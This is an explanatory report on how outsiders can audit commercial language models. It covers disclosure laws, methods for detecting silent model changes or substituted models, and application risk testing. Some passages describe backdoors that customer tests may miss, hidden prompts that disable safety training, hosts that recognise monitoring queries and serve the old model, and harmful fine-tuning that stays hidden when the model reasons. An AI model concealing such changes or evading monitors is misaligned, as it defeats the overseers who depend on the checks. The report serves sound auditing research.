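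Scores also depend on how demanding the question is. All 13 companies in the index earned the point for publishing a changelog, but Abraham and Bucknall examined what the changelogs contained and found far less disclosure. The index's average has fallen since 2024 partly because the questions got harder. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the two editions, and Wan and colleagues made several of the others stricter. The drop also reflects companies disclosing less. AI21, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

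The scores also depend on how much effort companies make. Companies could respond to their first scores, and the average rose by almost ten points after they clarified or added to their disclosures. A low score may partly mean that a company did not want to spend time on the exercise.

A high score does not prove that a disclosure is true, complete or up to date. xAI came joint last in the index overall, yet it earned three of the four points for disclosing its policy on how its model should behave. That same summer, the prompts it published omitted a line that the company later blamed for Grok's July failure. A score also does not measure safety, since a company could fully disclose that its model is dangerous and still earn every point.

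### California's training-data law

California has tried to compel disclosure through Civil Code section 3111, enacted as Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released to Californians since 2022, including free ones. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), describes the twelve topics that the documentation must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data.

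The law requires only a "high-level summary" of the datasets and does not define "high-level", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). Another law firm, Ervin Cohen & Jessup, explains that legislators chose this wording over a stricter duty to describe each dataset. Some developers may now argue that one collective summary is enough, perhaps with a list of sources that omits which source supplied what.

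OpenAI's summary lists broad categories of data, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data, and gives around 2018 as the start of collection. The insurer could not tell from this whether the training data included any Indian household policies. The law also requires developers to post documentation before releasing a substantial modification, so it partly covers updates. But even if a new system prompt counted as a substantial modification, the developer would have to document the training data and not the prompt.

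xAI sued in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law (1)* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company also argues that the law is too vague and that it violates the First Amendment, the US constitution's protection of free speech, by forcing xAI to speak about how it builds Grok. In early March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He faulted xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law (1)* (2026).

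xAI appealed. It maintains that the only interest California had put forward was "consumer curiosity", which is not enough to justify the law, as MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports. California's attorney general answered that the summaries give consumers facts they need to choose between models, which makes them ordinary commercial speech (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. One judge asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end, Popular AI reports. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

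xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals, but it is hard to see what a rival would learn from the summaries published so far, which use phrases like "public internet data". The same vagueness weakens California's claim that the summaries help people compare models. The ruling could matter beyond training data, because xAI wants the court to narrow the doctrine that allows states to require businesses to disclose facts. LawAI, a legal think tank, warns that xAI's arguments would call into question other AI transparency laws in California and New York.

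A legal duty to disclose does not guarantee a complete answer either. In a copyright case, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as material used to train its AI. The judge told the company's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The plaintiffs had lawyers and a judge to press for more, but someone who wants to know more than an AB 2013 summary provides would have to persuade the state to act or go to court.

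### Terms of service and safe harbours

Outsiders could get around some of these gaps by testing the models themselves, but the providers' terms may discourage them. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking (using standard tests to measure and compare models) or restrict competing uses in ways that could extend to it. Cohere has one of the two best scores for disclosure, but its terms contain the clearest restriction, forbidding use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five have broader clauses about competing products.

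The figure of six is best read as an upper limit, because a university researcher who publishes test results is not building a rival model, and people routinely test all of these models. Abraham and Bucknall's example of enforcement is Anthropic's decision in July 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, which press reports linked partly to benchmarking. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an independent auditor. But a vague clause can still deter people, such as researchers without a legal department, even if the provider never enforces it.

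Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a safe harbour, a rule that would protect people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, researchers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. Similar protections exist in copyright law, financial regulation and whistleblower law.

There are reasonable objections to this. Good faith is hard to judge, because a researcher who tests whether a model will help with a cyberattack sends much the same requests as someone planning one. A rival could also collect thousands of answers in the name of research and use them to train its own model. Strict conditions would limit such abuse but also exclude useful testers. A ban on commercial purposes could shut out firms that sell audits, as well as the insurer itself if it wanted to compare models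 before buying one. If researchers had to notify the provider beforehand, it could recognise their accounts and give them better answers than its customers get.

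## Detecting from outside when a served model changes

A customer who suspects an unannounced update can question the model repeatedly and compare its answers over time. This requires an API account and a record of earlier answers, but no one's cooperation. However, an unchanged model's answers also vary between requests, partly by design and partly because different chips round numbers differently. A useful test must distinguish a real change from this ordinary variation and be cheap enough to run all year.

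### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

The best-known early attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), put the same exam-style questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to decide whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

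Chen and colleagues traced much of GPT-4's apparent loss of mathematical ability to a change in how the model answered. Their prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. In March GPT-4 usually wrote out the steps, but in June it skipped them, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. It also called almost every number composite (not prime). Half of the numbers were composite, so this alone gave it a score of about 50%. It would have scored close to zero on a list of only primes.

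OpenAI offered the two versions as separate dated snapshots, so the results show how much successive versions can differ, not that OpenAI changed one in secret. Exams are also an expensive way to watch for silent updates. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project to test five models continuously that stopped after 40 days because of the cost.

### Inputs on which two words are nearly tied

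Chauvin and colleagues presented a much cheaper method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It tests only whether the model is the same as before, not whether its answers are good. The test starts from the hypothesis θ₀ = θ₁, where θ₀ is the model's weights when monitoring began and θ₁ is its weights now. The tester collects answers at both times and rejects the hypothesis if they differ too much. A new system prompt or a different chip can also alter the answers, and the test does not distinguish these causes from a change in weights.

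B3IT uses only the first token of each answer. A token is the unit in which a model writes, and it may be only part of a word. The model gives every candidate token a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the software's choice is. At temperature 1, the software picks a token that scores slightly below the top one almost as often as the top one, but near temperature 0 it picks the top one nearly every time.

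On most inputs, a low temperature hides small changes. If "Yes" scores well above every other word, the model will still answer "Yes" after a slight change in its weights. Chauvin and colleagues call the exceptions border inputs, on which two or more words tie for the highest score. Suppose two words have equal scores and an update raises one of them by 0.01. At temperature 1, that word's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need more than 100,000 answers to notice. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, which a handful of answers would reveal.

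Chauvin and colleagues express this as a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR²(h) = (1/τ²) · h<sup>T</sup> J<sup>T</sup> Σ J h

Here h is the direction in which the weights changed, J describes how strongly each word's score responds to the weights, Σ describes how the probability is spread over the words, and τ is the temperature. With only two possible words, the formula reduces to p(1 − p)d²/τ², where p is the probability of one word and d is how much more the change moves one score than the other. If the words have equal scores, p(1 − p) stays at ¼ as τ falls towards zero, so the ratio grows without limit. If one word has a higher score, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than τ², so the ratio falls to zero. For small changes, this ratio determines how often even the best possible test will miss the change.

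Exact ties should be extremely rare, but Chauvin and colleagues found many. They think this is because computers store the scores with limited precision and because small differences between runs can tip a near-tie either way. Numerical noise therefore helps with this comparison, even though it makes others difficult.

During setup, the tester sends many very short random inputs, three times each, at the lowest temperature available, and keeps those that produce more than one first word, called border inputs. On most of the commercial services that Chauvin and colleagues tried, finding one took fewer than 1,500 requests. The tester then sends five border inputs 50 times each and records how often each word appears. To check for a change later, the tester sends the same five inputs three times each and compares the results with the record.

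### How often chance looks like a change

Suppose an unchanged model answers a border input with "red" and "blue" equally often. The simplest version of the test raises an alarm if a word from the original record is missing from the new answers. The chance that ten new answers are all the same is 2 × (½)¹⁰, or about 0.2%, so ten identical answers are strong evidence of a change if the tester checked only one input, once. The tester needs more answers when more words are equally likely. With three such words, at least one will be missing from ten answers about 5% of the time.

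Repeated testing makes false alarms much more common. Someone who checks 100 two-word inputs, and raises an alarm if any gives ten identical answers, has an 18% chance of a false alarm. Someone checking a single input every hour should expect about 17 false alarms a year. Requiring 20 identical answers would cut this to about one in 60 years, but each check would take twice as many queries.

Combining the inputs is more efficient than judging each one separately. Three identical answers to one input mean little, since they occur by chance a quarter of the time. But the probability that five independent inputs all do this in the same check is only 1 in 1,024. Chauvin and colleagues similarly average the differences across their five inputs. They found that sending five inputs ten times each worked better than sending one input 50 times, which costs the same.

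A tester can also wait to see whether a change lasts. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored real services, they counted a change only if the answers had matched the record for at least four days and then differed from it for at least four more. This removes most flukes but delays the alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this trade-off between false alarms and delay as a general feature of monitoring. Grok's July failure lasted 16 hours, so the four-day rule would have missed it.

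### What B3IT found

To measure B3IT's accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues altered nine open-weight models by known amounts. They trained some versions further, using from one to 4,096 examples, deleted weights from others and added random noise to the rest. They rated each test on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfectly separating changed models from unchanged ones. B3IT scored 0.9 at an estimated cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The closest rival with black-box access scored 0.88 and would have cost $67. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the only change was further training on a single example.

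They then looked for border inputs on 131 commercial services, covering 78 models from 34 companies, and found at least one on 78% of the services. They reached the services using OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models through one API. They left out any service that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the result is weak evidence about the most expensive models. The search failed completely on two services whose API hid the reasoning the model wrote before its answer, because the tester could not see the first word.

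Chauvin and colleagues monitored a separate, earlier group of 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Only one has clear public confirmation. The host Together AI announced in its changelog that on 29 January it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Two more changes, both on services offering DeepSeek-V3-0324, may reflect Together AI's announced replacement of that model. The causes of the other five are unknown, as is the number of changes the test missed. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per service per year.

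B3IT would probably have missed much of the 2025 failures of Grok and Claude. xAI said that Grok's July failure affected only the bot on X, so a customer testing xAI's API would have noticed nothing. Claude's misrouting at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A check of 15 requests would have had about an 11% chance of including a misrouted one, and because the routing tended to keep sending a user to the same server, some testers might never have reached a faulty one. B3IT is much better suited to changes that affect every request and last for days.

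### Tracking log probabilities

A tester with grey-box access can learn more from each request. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the model's leading candidates for each word. With black-box access, a tester has to estimate those probabilities by sending the same prompt repeatedly.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent models the letter "x" and asked for one token. They averaged each candidate token's log probability over the earlier replies and over the later ones, then measured the gap between the averages. To test whether chance could explain the gap, they shuffled all the replies into two random groups many times and counted how often those groups differed by at least as much. They estimated that hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that compare written answers.

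Chauvin and colleagues used this approach to monitor 189 services from ten companies every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because the published weights stay the same. None of the 19 OpenAI services showed a change. They also wrote to several companies about changes they had suspected earlier. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius would not share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

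This kind of access depends on the company's goodwill. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token checks impossible there, whether or not OpenAI intended that. A company could also recognise a stream of requests for "x" and answer them with the old model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that being caught doing this would damage a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

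### Whether a host serves the model it advertises

Comparing a service with its own past behaviour cannot reveal that it has run the wrong model from the first day. A host that charges for a large model can save money by answering with a smaller one or a quantised copy. To detect this, the customer needs a separate reference, usually a copy of the genuine model.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several tests that use only a model's written answers.

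| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the model's writing style | About 50% accuracy on quantised copies, no better than guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | At best it names its family and developer, and a system prompt can make it name another |
| Compare scores on a standard exam | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy 77.8% |
| Compare large samples of answers statistically | No better than chance when the host substituted a quantised copy for 20% of requests |
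| Compare exact answers with randomness turned off | API services never matched a local copy exactly across 100 prompts |

A host could also recognise questions from a well-known exam and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues found that log probabilities gave much stronger evidence, but a host can stop returning them. They consider the most robust remedy to be attestation, in which secure hardware signs a statement of which model it is running, but hosts would have to adopt it.

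In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) made their test harder to recognise by using ordinary prompts from real conversations. For each of 100 prompts, the tester gets one answer from the host and 100 from a genuine copy of the model running locally. The tester scores every answer by how highly the genuine model ranks the words in it, then finds where the host's answer falls among the 100 local ones. If both models are the same, the host's answer is equally likely to land in any position, so its positions across the 100 prompts should be spread evenly. A cluster at one end suggests the host is running a different model.

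Zhu and colleagues simulated hosts that replaced anywhere from none to all of their answers with those of an altered version of the model. Averaged over that range, the test detected hidden prompts that switch off a model's safety training 86% to 90% of the time. It detected copies with 4-bit weights 39% to 64% of the time and 8-bit copies only 5% to 13% of the time, little better than the 5% false-alarm rate the test allows. On real services, it almost always found that Llama 3.2 3B behaved differently on Nebius and Novita than on a local machine. Different settings could have the same effect, so this does not prove that either host was dishonest.

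Honest hosts do run the same model in different ways. One may use a higher temperature, another may discourage repetition, and a third may add a short system prompt. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for this. They reasoned that an honest setting shifts all of a host's answers together, whereas occasional substitution leaves a few odd answers among many normal ones. The tester uses the genuine model to calculate how surprising each answer is:

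z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The tester then finds the temperature at which the z scores of the whole batch balance around zero, which removes most of the shared shift, and counts the answers that still score above 3. The host fails if there are more of these than the genuine model produces under any of 16 to 19 honest configurations, allowing for chance.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 services that they judged honest from the hosts' documentation and a short check. No service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. They then simulated hosts that replaced 10% of their answers with another model's. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the test caught at least 69% of these hosts in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and answer length. In the main comparison on short answers, their adaptation of the test by Zhu and colleagues caught none.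 API-TAIL did worst on long answers when the previous release of a Qwen model, as served by its developer, replaced the current one. The detection rate was then at most 7%, even when the old release produced a quarter of the answers.

The results also depend on which settings count as honest. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties and similar settings off the honest list, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own service rose to 26.9%. In at least 79% of audits, the full version of the test failed a service that openly adds its own system prompt. Some customers would call that a false alarm, but others would want to know about the added prompt.

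Both tests need the genuine model's weights, so they work only for open-weight models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) check resellers of closed models against the developer's own API. They ask a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours, because models have characteristic favourites even when asked to choose at random. The tester puts five such questions to the reseller 50 times each and compares the choices with 1,000 answers per question from the developer's API. For the four models whose costs they examined in detail, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the verdict was right more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents. As with the other tests, a change in settings can look like a substitution.

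The method assumes that the developer's own API serves the model the developer says it does. The insurer could use the method to compare a reseller's Claude with Anthropic's. If it found suitable border inputs, it could also use B3IT to compare Anthropic's service today with last month's. But the insurer has no genuine copy of Claude, so it could not use either test to check whether Anthropic is serving the model described in its system card.

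### Whether a change matters

An alarm from any of these methods shows only that something has changed. A bug fix, a cheaper chip or a newly planted backdoor could each set it off. In their paper on log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their method as a cheap first check that prompts a closer investigation. Investigators then have to test particular kinds of behaviour and give error margins for those results.

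Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives the example of a model whose rate of harmful answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. To tell whether that is a real change, one must know how much the rate varies when the model stays the same. Kaplan therefore first compares two sets of answers from one unchanged model, which should show no difference. The questions test whether a model seeks extra resources for itself, accepts being stopped or modified, and refuses harmful requests. To check that the test responds to real changes, Kaplan trained two small open-weight models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. The test could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points.

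One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning off, its answers grew steadily worse as the share of harmful advice in its training rose. With reasoning on, they looked no worse than those of a version trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. A customer who tests a model with reasoning on, then turns reasoning off to save money, could therefore miss a serious problem.

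Kaplan also describes work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. Between the tests, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. Such a change matters far more to customers than a shift in the first word of a reply to "x". But according to Kaplan, none of the earlier studies that tracked models' behaviour from outside, including this one and the 2023 ChatGPT study, gives the smallest change its method could detect.

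## What a business that rents a model can test and control

Whether a change in a rented model will hurt anyone depends on how the customer uses the model, and the customer knows this better than the provider does. In *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, Pinacho-Davidson (2026) proposes a way to check AI systems that relies on this knowledge.

The proposal assumes that a business renting a model cannot make the provider open its organisation or its model to inspection. Pinacho-Davidson does not expect regulators to do this soon either, because most ethical commitments by AI companies are voluntary. The proposal instead draws on "zero trust", an approach to computer security that assumes no component is safe and keeps checking whatever the operator can reach. A customer can reach the application, which consists of the model and the customer's own instructions,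 documents, software and staff procedures. Wrong answers affect people through the application, and national law and professional rules already apply there.

### From severity to risk

The first stage is a general black-box test of the model. Automated scanners such as Garak and Promptfoo send it many prompts designed to bring out falsehoods, scams, malicious code and other bad answers. Pinacho-Davidson would also record how much effort the tester needed to get each bad answer. A dangerous answer to an ordinary question is worse than one that takes an elaborate trick, because ordinary users may get it by accident. This stage measures how severe the model's bad behaviour is, regardless of what the model is used for.

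The second stage tests the model inside the customer's deployment. Pinacho-Davidson calls this "grey-box" evaluation. The tester has information about the customer's users, rules, documents and connected software but, unlike in the usual sense of the term, still gets no signals from inside the model. The tester can check whether the retrieval step found the right document and whether the answer agrees with it. To get from severity to risk, the tester considers who will use the system, in what sector, and what a wrong answer would lead to. A tendency to invent facts is equally severe in a model that supports gamers and one that advises patients, but the risk is very different.

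Every important answer would also generate a digitally signed report listing the sources, software components and decisions behind it. The signature would show that nobody had altered the report, but not that its explanation was right. Models give plausible reasons when asked, but these need not be true (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*).

### A clinic's appointment assistant

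In *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare*, Hasan, Salman and colleagues (2026) tested CareConnect, an assistant they built to book, move and cancel medical appointments. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and must not give medical advice. In tests with fictional patients, it handled 624 of 680 scenarios correctly, including 144 of the 150 safety scenarios, which covered emergencies and requests for advice or a diagnosis. The paper does not explain the six safety failures.

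Suppose a clinic plans to use a similar assistant. In the first stage, the model tells a tester what dose of a painkiller to take. This failure is severe because the tester didn't need to trick the model. In the second stage, the tester writes the way patients do: "My chest has felt tight since this morning. Can I come in on Thursday?" The assistant offers Thursday at ten. In response to four of 100 such messages, it books an appointment when it should have directed the patient to emergency care.

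Pinacho-Davidson's framework builds on a scoring system from Pinacho-Davidson, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal for Evaluating the Operational Risk for ChatBots*. Simplified to a single test, the score is:

risk = 10 × failure rate × ease of failure × users' age × sector (10 at most)

The ease-of-failure factor is 1.1 if nobody provoked the failure, 0.77 if the user asked for it and 0.44 if it took an advanced attack. The age factor is 1.5 for users under 18 or over 65, and 0.5 for those aged 18 to 29. Health has the top sector ranking, taken here as 1. If most of the clinic's patients are over 65, the score is 10 × 0.04 × 1.1 × 1.5 × 1 = 0.66. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 count as low risk. The assistant would have to mishandle about 55% of the messages to reach the "critical" band, which starts at 9.

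The clinic would be foolish to accept that rating, because a patient with a heart attack who waits until Thursday may die. The formula accounts for the harm of a single failure only crudely, based on the sector. The 2026 framework calls for testers to consider consequences but gives no formula for them. The clinic could instead decide in advance to treat any missed emergency as a high risk, however rare.

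The business then needs a control, preferably one that does not depend on the model. In CareConnect, ordinary software searches each message for English or Arabic patterns that suggest an emergency before the message reaches GPT-4o. If it finds one, it sends a fixed reply and bypasses the model. This filter would work the same way even if OpenAI changed GPT-4o, but it recognises only wordings that somebody anticipated. The clinic would have to add patterns for the four messages that failed, test again with new wordings, and pass doubtful cases to a receptionist. Even if 150 tests produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence.

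Better instructions can help too. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 open-weight models narrow roles, such as scheduling medical appointments, and asked them questions outside those roles. Llama 3.3 70B refused about 70% of the plainly irrelevant questions but only 4% of those disguised to look relevant. Adding a reminder of its instructions improved its overall score by 41%. Those models are old now, but a clinic could run a similar test on whichever model it rents.

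### Evidence for the framework

The 2026 framework is a proposal, and Pinacho-Davidson reports no experiments with it. Pinacho-Davidson and colleagues tested the 2025 scoring system in one small trial, on a chatbot that answered questions about a university's rules, using three small models that were already dated.

The trial exposed a weakness in the scoring. One model, Neural Chat, wrote scam messages in at least 96% of the tests that asked for them, yet its score for risk to other people never exceeded 3.0 out of 10. The formula lowers the score because it ranks education as a low-impact sector, although the scam's victims may have no connection to the university. Finance and insurance also rank low, so the formula would similarly lower the score for the insurer with the burst-geyser claim. The ranking combines the cost of data breaches in each sector with the extent of AI policy there,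 and neither measures the harm wrong answers can do.

A pilot launched in 2025 by AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by a Singapore government agency, gives better evidence that testing applications is practical. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes how the pilot matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. An outside firm had to test each application, not just the underlying model. Almost all the applications were already in use, mostly with people overseeing them. The pilot did not test Pinacho-Davidson's scores. A successor programme was still running in May 2026, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

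### Auditing the provider as well

Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, argue that auditing applications is necessary but not enough. They propose independent audits at three levels:

- **Governance:** auditors examine how the provider manages risk, assigns responsibility and documents its work. They need access to records and staff.
- **Model:** before release, auditors test the model's performance, robustness and truthfulness, and whether it leaks training data. They need the model itself and its training data.
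- **Application:** auditors check that a product's purpose is lawful and fits the model's intended uses, then assess its effects on people before and after launch. Black-box access is often enough.

Each audit informs the others. A model audit might find that a model misses symptoms that patients mention casually. The clinic's auditor would then know to test for this, and the provider could use reports of missed emergencies to improve the model for every clinic.

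Mökander and colleagues argue against auditing only applications, because some faults are easier to fix at the source. They cite research showing that commercial systems for classifying gender from photographs were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The providers quickly improved their systems after the findings came out. A customer could have discovered the problem, but only the providers could fix it for everyone. Some faults, such as a backdoor with an obscure trigger, may also never show up in a customer's tests.

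Pinacho-Davidson accepts the three levels and does not present the framework as a replacement for governance of the provider. The disagreement with Mökander and colleagues is mainly about what is feasible. Their three-level scheme needs the provider's active cooperation, and they leave open who would carry out the audits. A clinic choosing an assistant this year can ask a provider for evidence of the first two audits, but it cannot conduct them.

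### What to put in the contract

A customer can try to get some cooperation through its contract. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems*, a February 2026 article by the technology executive Kostakis Bouzoukas on a Columbia Law School site, recommends that company boards insist on four things before launching a product that depends on an outside model:

- **Control of updates:** the supplier gives notice of changes, and the customer can test them before they reach users and quickly reverse them if necessary.
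- **A clear data boundary:** the parties specify what data leaves the customer's systems, where it goes, how long the supplier keeps it and what must never leave. Technical controls enforce this.
- **Access to evidence:** the customer can see the logs it needs to investigate a failure, and can reproduce the failure without relying only on the supplier's explanation.
- **Joint handling of incidents:** both sides agree on severity levels, response times and named contacts.

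Bouzoukas also says that within one business day of a serious incident or a significant change by the supplier, managers should be able to show what changed, whom it affected and which controls worked. This test is very demanding, given that Anthropic itself took weeks to trace the Claude bugs of 2025.

Standard terms offer far less. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) reviewed the public terms and documentation of OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and the host Together AI in October 2026. No contract guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes to it. Some companies promise notice before retiring a model, but in documentation they can edit. Facchini could compare the promise with what happened in two cases, and both companies gave less notice than promised. OpenAI's policy was six months' notice, but it gave three for a version of GPT-4.1, and Mistral did the same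 with one of its models. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) likewise found that every generative AI service it examined could change without notice and that none guaranteed quality.

Facchini notes that privately negotiated contracts may be better. Bouzoukas's example of dependence on a supplier is Apple, which agreed to base its next models on Google's. Apple can negotiate over updates in a way that a clinic cannot.

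| Control | Who can put it in place | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Logging requests, answers and the reported model name | Customer alone | The provider supplies the name |
| Checking outputs with rules or another model | Customer alone | Misses failures that nobody anticipated |
| Human review | Customer alone | Reviewers may start approving everything |
| A fallback supplier | Customer alone, with preparation | The second model needs its own tests and may share the first one's faults |
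| Staying on one snapshot | Customer, if the provider offers it | The provider can retire it or change the filters around it |
| Notice, testing and reversal of updates | Provider must agree | Depends on bargaining power |
| Provider's logs and joint incident response | Provider must agree | Depends on bargaining power |

A fallback supplier protects a customer against outages and unwelcome updates, but not against faults common to many models. Facchini had models from five providers decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, while changing only the founder's name and university. The models favoured graduates of elite universities in all 16 rounds of testing over 13 months, so switching supplier would not have removed this bias.

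The form of the bias did change. When DeepSeek's older model invested, it gave elite graduates about €30,000 more on average. With its successor, that gap fell to about €9,400, but the gap in how often the model invested at all grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. A fund that checked only the amounts would have recorded an improvement. Facchini therefore advises customers to test the decision to invest as well as the amount, and to test again when they receive a retirement notice or a model name is redirected. They should also keep the exact prompts and scoring rules, so that they do not mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

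### The burden on customers

A serious objection to relying on these checks is that they give the most work to the people who know least about the model. Reed and colleagues observe that the companies that adapt models for particular uses are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers. Placing all the regulatory duties on any one party would make it answer for things it can neither know nor control. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), which examines AI in emergency settings, argues that even well-meaning buyers lack information about the models inside the products they buy, and that easy access through APIs makes specialist knowledge seem unnecessary. The EU AI Act requires providers to pass some information to businesses that build on their models, but those businesses still have to understand it.

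The objection is stronger against making customers solely responsible than against asking them to test. Reed and colleagues also say that developers do not know how people will use their models, while users understand their own use best. The clinic is the right party to find out how its elderly patients describe chest pain, but that does not mean it should take the blame for a hidden fault in GPT-4o. Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible, but would have regulation recognise that others in the supply chain share responsibility, according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented.

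Cost is a harder problem. If a thousand clinics rent the same model, each may pay to discover the same fault. Outside testers can supply the missing skills, but the organisers of Singapore's pilot found human experts essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to EDB, the country's economic development agency. A hospital group could probably afford such experts. A practice with two doctors would more likely have to trust the company that sold it the assistant, and that company may itself be renting the model.

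## How much access an auditor needs, measured in three experiments

A two-doctor practice could rely on an outside auditor instead of testing a rented model itself, but the provider might give the auditor only an ordinary API account. Auditors and researchers disagree about how much anyone can do with that level of access.

### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues think black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so testers have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a backdoor. They also can't examine the parts of a system separately. When an assistant refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. A tester who sees only the refusal cannot tell how the model would behave if someone got past the filter.

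Black-box results can also mislead. A lending model might pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while still relying on biased reasoning. When testers find a fault, they learn little about its cause, so the fault is harder to repair.

An auditor with the weights can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer, instead of guessing. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on an open model, then tried them on the closed ones.

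White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose testers worry that a chatbot tailors its answers to each user's politics. They could read a thousand conversations without seeing this happen, and it might still happen in the next one. With white-box access, they could examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. If nobody could tell from those numbers whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be much stronger evidence that the chatbot treats both alike.

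Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, replied in *Black box auditing is fine*, a 2024 post on her blog mathbabe. She agrees that a black-box audit cannot locate or explain a fault, but she thinks an auditor should only decide whether something is going wrong, such as a healthcare algorithm treating Black patients badly. The engineers who will fix the fault should find its cause, and an auditor who also sold repairs would have a reason to look for faults they could repair. O'Neil also doesn't mind how a system reasons, as long as it consistently passes a well-designed set of discrimination tests.

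O'Neil's best argument concerns the choice of inputs. She uses all the historical data she can get instead of inventing test cases, which is more convincing because the data shows how a system treated actual people. But this also narrows the disagreement, because the data comes from the company, which supplies it voluntarily or because a regulator insists. Someone with only an API account would not have it. In Casper and colleagues' terms, O'Neil combines black-box access with a good deal of access to records.

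Historical data also has gaps. A new model has no history, and a backdoor that nobody has triggered does not appear in the records. O'Neil is writing about systems that make decisions about people, where the harm shows up in the decisions. Casper and colleagues also worry about general-purpose models with dangerous abilities that nobody has yet brought out. Each side may be right about the audits it has in mind, and experiments can help show which view applies to which audits.

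### Varying access, queries and computing power together

Goyal and colleagues pointed out in November 2026 that the argument about access leaves out two other things an auditor needs, data and computing power. They set up three audit tasks and varied all three resources in combination. For each combination, they trained a probe, a small neural network that does the auditor's job, and tested it on cases it had not seen. The number of queries or answers available to the probe stood for data, and the probe's size stood for computing power.

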